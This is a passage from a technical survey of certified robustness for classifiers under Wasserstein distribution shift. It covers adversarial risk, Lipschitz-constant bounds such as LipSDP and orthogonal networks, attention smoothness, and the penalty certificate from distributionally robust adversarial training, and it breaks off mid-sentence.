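Researchers who study adversarial examples call the average of the per-input worst losses "adversarial risk". For the zero-one loss, adversarial risk is the share of inputs within distance r of a mistake.

Chu's result linking this average to the W_∞ ball applies to samples. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove equality for general distributions. Their argument starts from the fact that Q lies within W_∞ distance r of P exactly when some coupling moves no mass farther than r. The adversary therefore does best by moving each input to the worst point within distance r of it, because the choice for one input doesn't restrict the choice for another.

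This plan has to be a measurable function, or the average is undefined. Pydi and Jog show that a classifier's error region can be a Borel set, the usual condition for measurability, even when the set of points within r of it is not. In Euclidean space, their equality still holds for any loss that is Lebesgue measurable in the input, which covers any classifier engineers are likely to build.

Adversarial risk never exceeds the worst-case risk over a W_1 ball of the same radius r. In Theorem 2, Cranko and colleagues consider an attacker who can set a different perturbation limit for each input, as long as the limits average at most r. Setting every limit to r gives adversarial risk, and they prove that no choice of limits gives a higher risk than the W_1 worst case.

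For the ten points, the allowances may total 10·0.05 = 0.5. Moving the two nearest points to the boundary uses 0.3, which doesn't leave enough to move the third. The intermediate attacker therefore reaches an error rate of 20%, compared with 26.7% under W_1 and 0% under W_∞. The 6.7 percentage points between the intermediate attacker and W_1 come from splitting the third point's mass, which an attacker who moves whole points can't do. Cranko and colleagues prove that this gap closes if P has no point masses and is concentrated on a compact set where the loss is continuous, but a finite sample consists entirely of point masses.

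On real images the order of the ball matters even more. Le and colleagues searched for a nearby misclassified version of each test image, then solved a linear program to find what share of each image's mass to move. For one network per dataset, the table gives the lowest accuracy any of their attacks reached. They measured each change by the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The radius was 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

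| Dataset | No shift | W_∞ | W_2 | W_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | 52.9% | 25.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

Each attack constructs an actual distribution inside the ball, so the true worst-case accuracy is no higher than the accuracy under attack. No valid certificate over the W_1 ball can therefore guarantee an error rate below 87% for the CIFAR-10 network. Under W_1, the worst-case error reaches 100% once r is at least the average of d, so the zero accuracies imply that the average distance from a CIFAR-100 test image to a misclassified input is at most about 8/255.

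### (ε,δ)-robustness

Some authors state the guarantee as a condition that a classifier either meets or fails. Chu calls a classifier (ε,δ)-robust if at most a fraction δ of the sample points have a misclassified input within distance ε. Equivalently, its adversarial risk at radius ε is at most δ. In the ten-point example, two points lie within 0.25 of the boundary, so the classifier is (0.25, 0.2)-robust.

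Chu's distributional counterpart requires the error rate to be at most δ on every distribution in a Wasserstein ball:

sup { Q(f(X) ≠ Y) : W_p(Q, P_N) ≤ ε } ≤ δ

Here f(X) is the predicted label and Y is the true label. Chu gives a sufficient condition and a necessary condition for this, both built from curves that enclose the growth of the loss.

For W_1, Ho-Nguyen and Wright give a test that is both. It uses the average distance to a mistake over the share δ of the mass that lies nearest to one. The requirement holds exactly when δ times this average is at least ε. In finance, the average over the worst share of outcomes is called conditional value-at-risk. With ε = 0.05, the ten points fail the test for δ = 0.2, since 0.2·0.15 = 0.03, and pass for δ = 0.3, since 0.3·0.2 = 0.06.

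The ramp loss also converts the pointwise guarantee into a distributional one at a smaller radius. If a classifier is (ε,δ)-robust, the ramp loss with margin ε is at most 1 on a share δ of the points and 0 on the rest. Over a W_1 ball of radius r, the error rate is then at most

δ + r/ε

For the ten points, (0.25, 0.2)-robustness bounds the error rate at 0.2 + 0.05/0.25 = 40% for r = 0.05, which is well above the exact 26.7% but not vacuous. If engineers certify every sample point to a distance of 0.14, the formula gives a bound of about 7% for a W_1 ball of radius 0.01. For a ball of radius 0.14, it gives 100%, which guarantees nothing. The many existing methods that certify inputs one at a time can therefore produce distributional certificates, provided that the shift is much smaller than the certified distances.

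### The price of changing a label

All the numbers so far assume fixed labels. In general, the cost of moving an example is

‖x′ − x‖ + κ, if the label changes, and ‖x′ − x‖ otherwise

An infinite κ rules out any change in class proportions, which can exclude even the source distribution from a ball around the sample. Suppose that 1% of a population has cancer and a hospital samples 1,000 people. The chance that the sample includes exactly ten people with cancer is about 13%. With any other number, the source distribution is infinitely far from the sample distribution, so no ball of finite radius around the sample contains it.

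An infinite κ also means an input keeps its label however far it moves, even if it ends up looking like a typical member of the other class. Pydi and Jog point out that a perfect classifier can therefore have positive adversarial risk. The risk can be zero only if the two classes lie at least 2r apart.

When κ is finite, the adversary can also turn a right answer into a wrong one by changing the label, which counts the same as moving the input a distance κ, however far the input is from the boundary. The exact formula still applies to a classifier with two labels if the smaller of d and κ replaces d. For the ten points, any κ of at least 0.3 leaves the worst-case error at 26.7%, because the inputs the adversary moves are no farther than κ from the boundary. The error rises to 28% at κ = 0.25 and to 50% at κ = 0.1.

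The ramp bound is easier to extend to label flips than the hinge bound, because a flip can raise the ramp loss by at most 1 but can raise the hinge loss without limit. The ramp loss therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most the larger of 1/m and 1/κ over inputs and labels together.

A finite κ allows class proportions to change, but it is a poor way to cover such changes. Suppose that cancer rises from 1% to 3% of patients and that healthy and cancerous scans lie at least 10 apart. The coupling must move 2% of the mass from healthy scans to cancerous ones, so the radius must be at least 0.02·10 = 0.2 even before the label cost is added. At that radius, moving inputs alone already raises the worst-case error for the ten points to 58%.

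Certifying each class separately and combining the results is better. Suppose the error rate is at most 5% on healthy patients and at most 20% on cancer patients, as long as the scans in each class shift by no more than r. The overall error rate is then at most 5.15% when 1% of patients have cancer, at most 5.45% when 3% do, and at most 20% whatever the prevalence.

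## Computing the Lipschitz constant of a trained model

For a linear classifier, L is the dual norm of the weights. For a neural network, the L in a certificate is almost always an upper bound, because the exact value is too hard to compute. The network turns an input into one score per class, and the loss turns the scores into a single number, so L is at most the product of their Lipschitz constants. With Euclidean distances, cross-entropy changes by at most √2 per unit of change in the scores, but the network's constant is harder to determine.

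### Why the exact constant is out of reach

A ReLU network alternates linear layers with the function ReLU(u) = max(0, u), applied to each neuron. A neuron is active when its input is positive. As long as the same neurons stay active, the network is linear, so each pattern of active neurons has a fixed slope. The network's Lipschitz constant is the steepest of these slopes, counting only patterns that some input produces. A network with h neurons can have up to 2^h patterns.

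*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proves that deciding whether a network's Lipschitz constant is below a given number is NP-hard, even with only two linear layers, because a method for doing so could also solve a known NP-hard quadratic optimisation problem on a hypercube.

An alternative that takes less compute is to multiply the norms of the layers. The norm of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, which equals the largest singular value of its weight matrix. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the product of the norms is a valid upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Cranko and colleagues, whose 2018 certificate uses this product, noted that each added layer can make the bound looser.

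Consider a network with two inputs and two neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(4x₁) + 4·ReLU(x₂)

The first layer multiplies x₁ by 4 and leaves x₂ unchanged, so its norm is 4. The second layer has weights 1 and 4, so its norm is √17 ≈ 4.12, and the product of the two norms is 16.49. The network's gradient is (4, 4) when both neurons are active, (4, 0) or (0, 4) when only one is, and zero otherwise. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore √32 ≈ 5.66, about a third of the product. At a radius of 0.02, L·r is 0.11 with the true constant and 0.33 with the product.

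The product is too large because it assumes that the direction the first layer stretches most is also the one the second layer stretches most. Here the first layer stretches x₁ most and the second stretches x₂ most. Scaman and Virmaux estimate the size of this error for an idealised network where each layer has one random dominant direction. In that network, each ReLU step multiplies the overestimate by about π, so with five linear layers the product is about a hundred times too large.

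The product of the layer norms can also overestimate the Lipschitz constant because it allows for patterns of active neurons that no input produces. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Each of its two layers has norm √2, so the product is 2. The network could have a slope of 2 only if both neurons were active at once, which is impossible.

### Semidefinite bounds

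LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, looks at all the layers together. Compare two inputs, and let uᵢ be the difference between the inputs to neuron i and vᵢ the difference between its outputs. The slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so vᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0. LipSDP gives each neuron a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest ρ such that, for all differences Δx and v,

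ρ·‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 2·Σ λᵢvᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ)

The right-hand side is never negative, so ‖Δf‖ ≤ √ρ·‖Δx‖, and √ρ is a valid bound. Finding the best ρ and λ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve. Using one weight for a whole layer reduces the computation. The results for the two-neuron network above are as follows.

| Method | Bound on the constant |
|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 16.49 |
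| LipSDP, one weight per layer | 10.45 |
| LipSDP, one weight per neuron | 5.66 |
| Exact value | 5.66 |

LipSDP doesn't always give the exact Lipschitz constant. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has constant 1, it gives 2, the same as the product of the layers' norms. This is because its constraints treat the neurons as independent and so allow both to have slope 1 at the same time.

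Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version that couples pairs of neurons, which they present as the most accurate, but it isn't safe to use. It assumes that the difference between two neurons behaves like a single neuron, which is false when their inputs change by the same amount but only one is active. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has Lipschitz constant 1, yet the coupled program accepts values of ρ arbitrarily close to 0. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) derives coupling constraints specifically for ReLU. On a small two-layer network, the full set lowers the bound from 1.2528 to 1.1817.

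The evidence that LipSDP is nearly exact on trained networks is also weaker than it looks. On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues found bounds close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. With ReLU activations, however, that norm can exceed the true constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the norm of its weight product is 2.

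The main obstacle is computing time. On networks with one hidden layer, the per-neuron version took 5 seconds for 500 neurons and 12 minutes for 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues handled 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes by cutting a 500-layer network into short pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, but this makes the result looser, as with the product bound, though to a lesser degree. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still finds LipSDP methods much less scalable than the product bound, despite several years of improvements. Randomised versions help. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a bound of 13.58 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, down from 35.45. At a radius of 0.02, that still gives an L·r of 0.27.

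### Networks built to have constant 1

Engineers can limit the constant in advance instead of measuring it after training. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so the product of the norms is 1. The resulting bound can still be loose. If we normalise the two-neuron network this way, the bound is 1 but the true constant is only 0.34.

An orthogonal weight matrix avoids the problem of successive layers stretching different directions most, because it preserves the length of every vector. The activation must also preserve length, which ReLU doesn't do because it sets negative values to zero. GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2019, divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group, which preserves length because it only reorders them. With groups of two, it is called MinMax or MaxMin.

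The absolute value function shows the difference between ReLU and MaxMin. ReLU can produce it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the product of the layer norms is then 2, so limiting each norm to 1 reduces the output to |x|/2. MaxMin can sort the pair (x/√2, −x/√2) and divide the difference by √2, which gives exactly |x| with every norm equal to 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that GroupSort networks can approximate any scalar function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region, though the proof uses the largest-coordinate norm and doesn't carry over directly to Euclidean distance. ReLU networks can do the same if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

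There are several ways to keep the matrices orthogonal. Parseval networks add a penalty to the training loss, which brings the matrices close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee exact orthogonality. Other designs compute each matrix from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the orthogonal matrices directly with small rotations and removes the accumulated rounding error once per epoch. This takes little enough computation to be practical for networks with two billion parameters.

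The guarantee also depends on computing the constant accurately. Power iteration, the usual algorithm for finding the largest singular value, approaches that value from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and overstates the certified distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a formal check of one published certifier, GloRo, that exposed exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images to a distance of 1.58, although attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than the certificate allows.

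### Certified accuracies and what they imply

Authors usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and certifies to a given distance. For a network with Lipschitz constant 1, the certified distance is the gap between the two highest scores, divided by √2. The table shows the best results that Hu and colleagues report for LipNeXt, next to BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues. Distances are Euclidean, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so 36/255 is about 0.14.

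| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
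| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |

The CIFAR results and BRONet's ImageNet results used extra training images from a generative model. LipNeXt's certified accuracy on ImageNet is half a percentage point higher than BRONet's, but it has two billion parameters compared with BRONet's 86 million. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for a distance of 1 on ImageNet, which reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

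These are per-input certificates. Over a W_∞ ball of radius 36/255 around the CIFAR-10 test set, they limit LipNeXt's error rate to 18.3%. The same figures also give a bound over a W_1 ball with fixed labels, through the ramp loss. With a margin m of 108/255, the ramp loss is at most 1 on the 18.3% of images without a certificate at 36/255, at most 2/3 on the next 13.1% and at most 1/3 on the next 12.8%. Its mean is therefore at most 31.3%, and at a W_1 radius r of 36/255 the term r/m adds 33.3%, for a bound of 64.6%. At a radius of 0.01, a margin of 36/255 gives a tighter bound of 25.4%. These bounds do not include sampling error.

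The published scores yield distributional certificates that aren't vacuous, but the shifts they cover are tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and brightening all of them by one level out of 255 moves the image by 0.22 in L2 distance, which is more than 36/255 (about 0.14).

### A kernel classifier with a computable bound

Cranko and colleagues (2020) use kernel classifiers rather than deep networks. These have the form f(x) = Σ γₐk(xₐ, x), where the kernel k measures how similar x is to a training point xₐ. With a Gaussian kernel, as in their MNIST test of the Lipschitz bound, f is a sum of bumps.

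The partial derivatives g₁, …, g_d of f belong to a space of functions with an inner product, in which gⱼ(x) is the inner product of gⱼ with the function k(x, ·). That function has length 1. The squared slope at x is therefore the sum of d squared inner products with one function of length 1. If we allow any function of length 1 in its place, the maximum is the largest eigenvalue of a d × d matrix:

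sup ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ λ_max(GᵀG), where (GᵀG)ᵢⱼ = ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩

On 100 random classifiers, this bound was much tighter than an older one based on the length of f itself.

To compute the matrix, Cranko and colleagues use the Nyström approximation, which replaces a function by its projection onto the kernels at n sampled points. In general, n may need to grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions d. But a Gaussian kernel is a product of one-dimensional kernels, so they need to approximate only one-dimensional inner products. Projection cannot increase a function's norm, so any error makes the estimate too low, which is the unsafe direction. Their Theorem 3 bounds this error. If the approximate eigenvalue is at most L², the true one is at most L² + ε with probability 1 − δ, provided that n is of order (1/ε²)·log(d/δ), up to further logarithms and constants that depend on the kernel. For periodic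 and Gaussian kernels, these constants grow at most logarithmically.

The approximation seems avoidable for the Gaussian kernel. The kernel depends only on x − y, so the inner product of two derivatives is a second derivative of the kernel, which has a simple formula.

The constraint λ_max ≤ L² is convex in the weights γ, so training remains a convex problem. Cranko and colleagues compared their kernel classifiers with ReLU and MaxMin Parseval networks that had three hidden layers of 1,024 units. They attacked all of them with 100 steps of projected gradient descent on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The Gaussian kernel had higher accuracy under attack on all three datasets, while the inverse kernel did about as well as the ReLU network.

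This comparison concerns attacks rather than certificates. The experiments with Euclidean attacks used L = 100 and moved the inputs by 1 to 6. L·r reaches 1 at r = 0.01, so the constraint alone gives no useful certificate at the distances tested. Training used a greedy search to choose the sampled points, and Theorem 3 doesn't cover that search. For CIFAR-10, the inputs were 512 features from a separately trained network, so the results don't cover changes to pixels unless someone also bounds that network's Lipschitz constant.

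### Attention and bounded regions

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain a layer with no finite Lipschitz constant. This layer, dot-product self-attention, replaces each vector, or token, in a sequence with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weight of token j in the average for token i is proportional to the exponential of a score based on the product of the two tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the slope of this map is unbounded.

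Three one-dimensional tokens, 0, s and −s, are enough to see why. Token i's output is an average of the tokens, with weights proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). For the token at 0, all three weights are 1/3. If this token moves slightly towards s, weight shifts from −s to s, and the average changes more when s and −s are farther apart. The slope of the average with respect to the token's position is the variance of the tokens plus 1/3, or (2s² + 1)/3. It is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

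Kim and colleagues propose replacing the dot product in self-attention with a negative squared distance. With some further restrictions on the weights, this makes the Lipschitz constant finite for every sequence length n, with a bound that grows like √n·log n. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, however, no known transformer has been certified to distances comparable with those of convolutional networks.

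The other option is to bound the inputs. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, show that if all n tokens have norm at most R, the Lipschitz constant of standard attention grows at most like R²√n. In the language model BERT, they found that the slope at real text inputs grew more slowly, roughly like n^(1/4), but it grew like √n at inputs they built to make it large.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that restricting the inputs is not a significant limitation because the set of possible inputs is finite. That is reasonable for text, where every token comes from a fixed vocabulary. Castin and colleagues add that transformers normalise tokens before attention, so R depends only on the model's parameters. But normalisation divides by the spread of a token's coordinates, so its slope becomes very large when the coordinates are nearly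 equal, and the normalising layer needs a bound as well.

No vocabulary limits payment amounts or sensor readings. A constant computed on a bounded region is valid only if both P and Q lie entirely inside it. Suppose engineers choose a region that just contains 10,000 observed payments. For any continuous distribution, on average about 100 of the next million payments will exceed the sample maximum, even without a shift. If the payments follow a Pareto distribution with tail index 1.5, about 35 of those 100 will be more than twice that maximum. In the attention example, doubling the largest values roughly quadruples the slope.

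If the loss lies between 0 and 1, we can correct the certificate by adding to its bound the probability mass of P and Q outside the region, but the mass for Q is usually unknown. Alternatively, we can clip the inputs so that they stay inside the region.

The slope at a single input, called the local Lipschitz constant, is easier to compute but only applies near that input. For a W_∞ ball, bounding the slope within r of each input is enough. In a W_1 ball, a small amount of probability mass can move any distance, so the bound must hold over the whole region. The largest slope in a sample of inputs is only a lower bound on L, so using it in the formula doesn't give a certificate.

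### Does a small constant cost accuracy?

The value of L by itself can't explain why LipNeXt's 57.0% on ImageNet is far below the roughly 90% of the best unconstrained classifiers. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 divides its Lipschitz constant by 100 and changes no prediction. Well-separated classes don't require a steep function either. If every member of one class is at least 2r from every member of the other, half the difference between a point's distances to the two classes is a function with Lipschitz constant 1 that classifies every member correctly, with a score of at least r in absolute value.

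The loss matters because it determines how large a margin the network is trained to reach. If a network with constant 1 separates two classes by a score gap of 0.1, cross-entropy is 0.64 when the network is right and 0.74 when it is wrong, so correcting a mistake reduces the loss by only 0.1. Dividing the scores by a small number, called the temperature, before computing the loss increases this difference. With a temperature of 0.01, the two losses are about 0.00005 and 10. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that a higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large distances and lowers clean accuracy. Subtracting a fixed offset from the correct class's score also encourages larger margins.

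Hu and colleagues' ImageNet results support this reply. Both versions of their two-billion-parameter design have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but clean accuracy is 57.0% when they train for a distance of 36/255 and 41.0% for a distance of 1. The larger margin accounts for the 16-point difference. However, a certificate depends on the margin relative to L, so the reply attributes the loss of accuracy to the margin instead of the constant but does not remove it. More data would reduce the loss somewhat. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

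## The penalty certificate from adversarial training

The Lipschitz certificate uses the steepest slope anywhere in the network, even if few examples lie near it. The penalty certificate of Sinha and colleagues depends instead on the worst perturbation of each training example, but it requires a smooth loss and a small shift.

### The training method

In the dual formula, every multiplier γ gives a valid bound, so Sinha and colleagues fix γ before training. In their experiments the cost of a move is the squared Euclidean distance and labels are fixed, which gives a certificate for a W_2 ball. For an input x₀ with label y, the penalised loss is

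φ_γ(x₀, y) = sup over x of { ℓ(x, y) − γ·‖x − x₀‖² }

Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw an example from the training data.
2. Starting at x₀, follow the gradient of the expression in braces uphill to an approximate maximiser x*. The experiments use 15 steps.
3. Take one gradient step on the network's parameters to reduce the ordinary loss at x*, with the label unchanged.

The third step also reduces the penalised loss. Changing the parameters moves x* slightly, but this has no first-order effect on that loss because x* is a maximum. The whole procedure takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training.

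Standard adversarial training lets every input move up to the same distance. With a penalty instead of a fixed limit, an input can move any distance as long as the loss rises by more than the penalty. Inputs therefore move farther where the loss is steep than where it is flat.

### Why the loss must be smooth

Gradient ascent is sure to find the highest point only if there are no other peaks where it could stop. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to the input changes by at most S per unit of distance. The second derivative of the loss along any line is then at most S, and the penalty subtracts 2γ from it. If 2γ is greater than S, the loss minus the penalty is strongly concave, so it curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. It therefore has a single peak, which gradient ascent approaches quickly. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ ≥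 S because they allow costs with half the curvature of the squared distance.

The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·(w·x))), with the earlier weights w = (3, 4), has a second derivative of at most 25/4 = 6.25, so γ must exceed 3.125 to make the penalised loss concave. If γ is only 1 and the correct label has a score of 6, gradient ascent stops almost immediately, at a penalised loss of 0.0025. Moving the input by 2.5 would give 0.25, a hundred times as much. When the search misses the maximum, the computed bound is too low to be a certificate.

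ReLU networks have this problem for every γ, because the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 and S is infinite. Suppose the loss is ReLU(x), with γ = 2 and x₀ = −0.1. The slope at x₀ is zero, so the search stays there and returns 0, but the true maximum is 0.025, at x = 0.15. The same thing happens to any input less than 1/(4γ) below the jump, a range that shrinks as γ grows but never disappears.

Sinha and colleagues also prove that finding the worst perturbation within a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks. The bound still holds for these networks, but there is no known efficient way to compute the penalised loss. They recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the flat half of ReLU with the curve e^u − 1.

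Engineers can bound S for a whole network from the norms of its layers. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) does this for small ELU networks, using a formula from Sinha and colleagues. Let a be the product of the norms so far, starting at 1, and b the bound on how fast the slope changes, starting at 0. A new layer with norm ν changes b to νb + ν²a² and then a to νa. After five layers, b is 5 if every norm is 1, but 1,984 if every norm is 2. The loss function adds its own factors. With a γ of 1,000, γ·r² would reach 1 at a radius of only 0.03.

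A loss can be smooth without having a finite Lipschitz constant L. The squared loss x² on the real line is one example. But on images, where pixel values are bounded, smoothness is the stronger requirement, as Bai, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*.

### The certificate and its achieved radius

Theorem 3 of Sinha and colleagues gives the certificate. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), for every network in the class and every radius r,

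worst-case risk ≤ γ·r² + E_{P_N}[φ_γ] + sampling error

The worst-case risk is the highest risk over the W_2 ball of radius r around the source distribution P. The sampling error depends on t. Sinha and colleagues write ρ for r², the mean squared distance.

The bound is tightest at the achieved radius, which is the root mean square distance between the training inputs and their perturbed versions x*. At this radius, γ·r² adds back the penalties that φ_γ subtracted, so the first two terms equal the mean loss on the perturbed examples. Those examples form a distribution inside the ball around P_N, so the worst-case risk over that ball cannot be less than their mean loss. The first two terms therefore equal the worst-case risk around the sample, but a bound for P must still include the sampling error.

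To see what happens at other radii, suppose P puts all its mass on the input (0.1, 0.1) with label +1, and the loss is logistic. The score is 0.7 and the unperturbed loss is 0.403. With a penalty of γ = 44.3, the input moves by 0.02, which is the achieved radius. With no sampling error, the certificates are as follows.

| Radius | Exact worst case over the W_2 ball | Penalty certificate, γ = 44.3 | Lipschitz certificate, L = 5 |
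|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.403 | 0.420 | 0.403 |
| 0.02 | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.503 |
| 0.04 | 0.474 | 0.491 | 0.603 |
| 0.2 | 0.854 | 2.191 | 1.403 |

The penalty certificate is much better than the Lipschitz certificate near the achieved radius but much worse at ten times that radius, because γ·r² grows with the square of the radius.

Training determines the achieved radius, so engineers can't set it directly. Bai and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty may be optimal for some radius but far from optimal for the one that matters. Engineers can cover a larger shift by recomputing the certificate with a smaller γ, but only down to S/2, below which the search for x* has no guarantee.

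Choosing γ after seeing the data also creates a statistical difficulty. Theorem 3 covers every γ at once, but its printed proof appears to treat γ as fixed. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) bounds the sampling error for all networks and penalties together. With a squared-distance cost, letting the penalty vary adds about as much complexity as two extra parameters, which is negligible for a neural network. The proof needs a bounded transport cost, which for squared distance means bounded inputs.

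### What each result assumes

Sinha and colleagues prove several results under different assumptions.

| Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| The bound without sampling error, for a known distribution | Loss and transport cost are continuous |
| Efficient search for x* | Loss is smooth in the input, and γ is large enough |
| Training approaches a stationary point (Theorem 2) | Loss is smooth in the input and the parameters, and γ is large enough |
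| The certificate with sampling error (Theorem 3) | A single limit M bounds the loss for all networks and inputs |
| The achieved radius is similar on the sample and the source (Theorem 4) | Inputs are bounded, the loss is smooth, and γ is large enough |

Theorem 3 requires a bounded loss so that the penalised loss also lies between −M and M. Replacing one of the N examples then changes the average by at most 2M/N, so a single unusual example can't distort it much. The inputs can be unbounded, although a finite radius covers only shifts with a finite mean squared distance from P. The certificate doesn't depend on Theorem 4.

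The sampling error term has to hold for every network that training could have produced, so it grows like √(d/N) for a class with d parameters and N training examples. With a million parameters and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this is about 4 before any constants, which is why Sinha and colleagues concede that the full bound may be too large for practical use.

### The experiments

The first experiment used two-dimensional Gaussian inputs, labelled by whether they were more or less than √2 from the origin. Sinha and colleagues removed the points between about 1.09 and 1.84 from the origin to leave a wide gap between the classes. They trained networks with two small hidden layers, using γ = 2.

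About 70% of the points belonged to the inner class, so a robust boundary should lie towards the outer edge of the gap. The penalty method pushed the boundary farther outwards than ordinary training or a simpler adversarial method. The boundary was close to symmetric with ELU activations but remained uneven with ReLU. The ELU network's certificate, plotted without the sampling error, was almost equal to the worst-case test loss near the achieved radius.

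The network trained on MNIST with γ ≈ 0.37 had three convolutional layers and ELU activations. It had at least 99% accuracy on clean test images, as did the networks trained by other methods, and it was more robust than those networks to projected gradient descent attacks.

The plotted certificate again omits the sampling error. The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data, but for the other 2% the search may have missed the worst input, which would make the certificate too low. If the loss is at most M, using M as the value for each of these examples corrects the bound and adds at most 0.02·M. The check behind the 98% may also be weaker than the theory requires, because Sinha and colleagues suggest checking concavity approximately, from the curvature of the loss at each training example, and this doesn't rule out greater curvature elsewhere.

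Halving γ to allow larger perturbations left more than 10% of the data without strong concavity. Sinha and colleagues say the method then becomes a heuristic, like its competitors. It still matched or outperformed them against imperceptible attacks, but did worse against large ones, especially attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel.

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* independently tests the penalty certificate on two Gaussian classes in the plane, shifting every input by the same vector. The certificate quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, and it was looser for wider and deeper networks. The test is somewhat unfavourable to the method because it requires γ to be at least S, when S/2 is enough for squared distance. Using S/2 would halve the γ·r² term, but the term would still grow with the square of r.

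### Certifying a test set

Sinha and colleagues also apply the bound to a set of test examples, with P_test in place of P_N:

average per-input worst loss ≤ worst-case risk around P_test ≤ γ·r² + E_{P_test}[φ_γ]

In the first term, each input can move by up to r. There is no sampling error, because P_test is known exactly. If the search for x* succeeds, the right-hand side is a proven upper bound on the loss after any shift that moves these test examples by a root mean square distance of at most r. The bound also depends on the labels being correct, and Sinha and colleagues allow labels that are only assumed.

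This version doesn't certify new examples from the source or shifts of the source. Extending it to them adds little error if engineers fix both the network and γ before they look at the test set, because the sampling error then concerns one function instead of a whole class. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 10,000 independent test examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds this error by about 0.012 with 95% confidence. Most of the sampling error in Theorem 3 therefore comes from certifying a network on its training data.

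### Robust overfitting

Experiments with standard adversarial training show that this penalty can reflect a real difference between performance on training and test data. For *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the test error rate under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Rice, Wong and Kolter call this robust overfitting.

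A certificate computed on the training data that leaves out sampling error could therefore improve while the network gets worse. Rice and colleagues found that stopping training early, at the best point, matched the gains of most newer training methods. None of the other remedies they tried improved much on this when used alone.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build the sampling error into the uncertainty set. Their method, SR-WDRO, first moves the sample distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at most ε. It then allows any distribution within a budget b of the result, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points. In training, this second step gives more weight to the perturbed examples with the highest losses, in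 case the sample contains too few hard examples. In *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) had already introduced a procedure, holistic robust training, that protects against both perturbations and sampling error.

Liu and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss over their set is an upper limit on the true expected loss, for all networks at once, with probability at least

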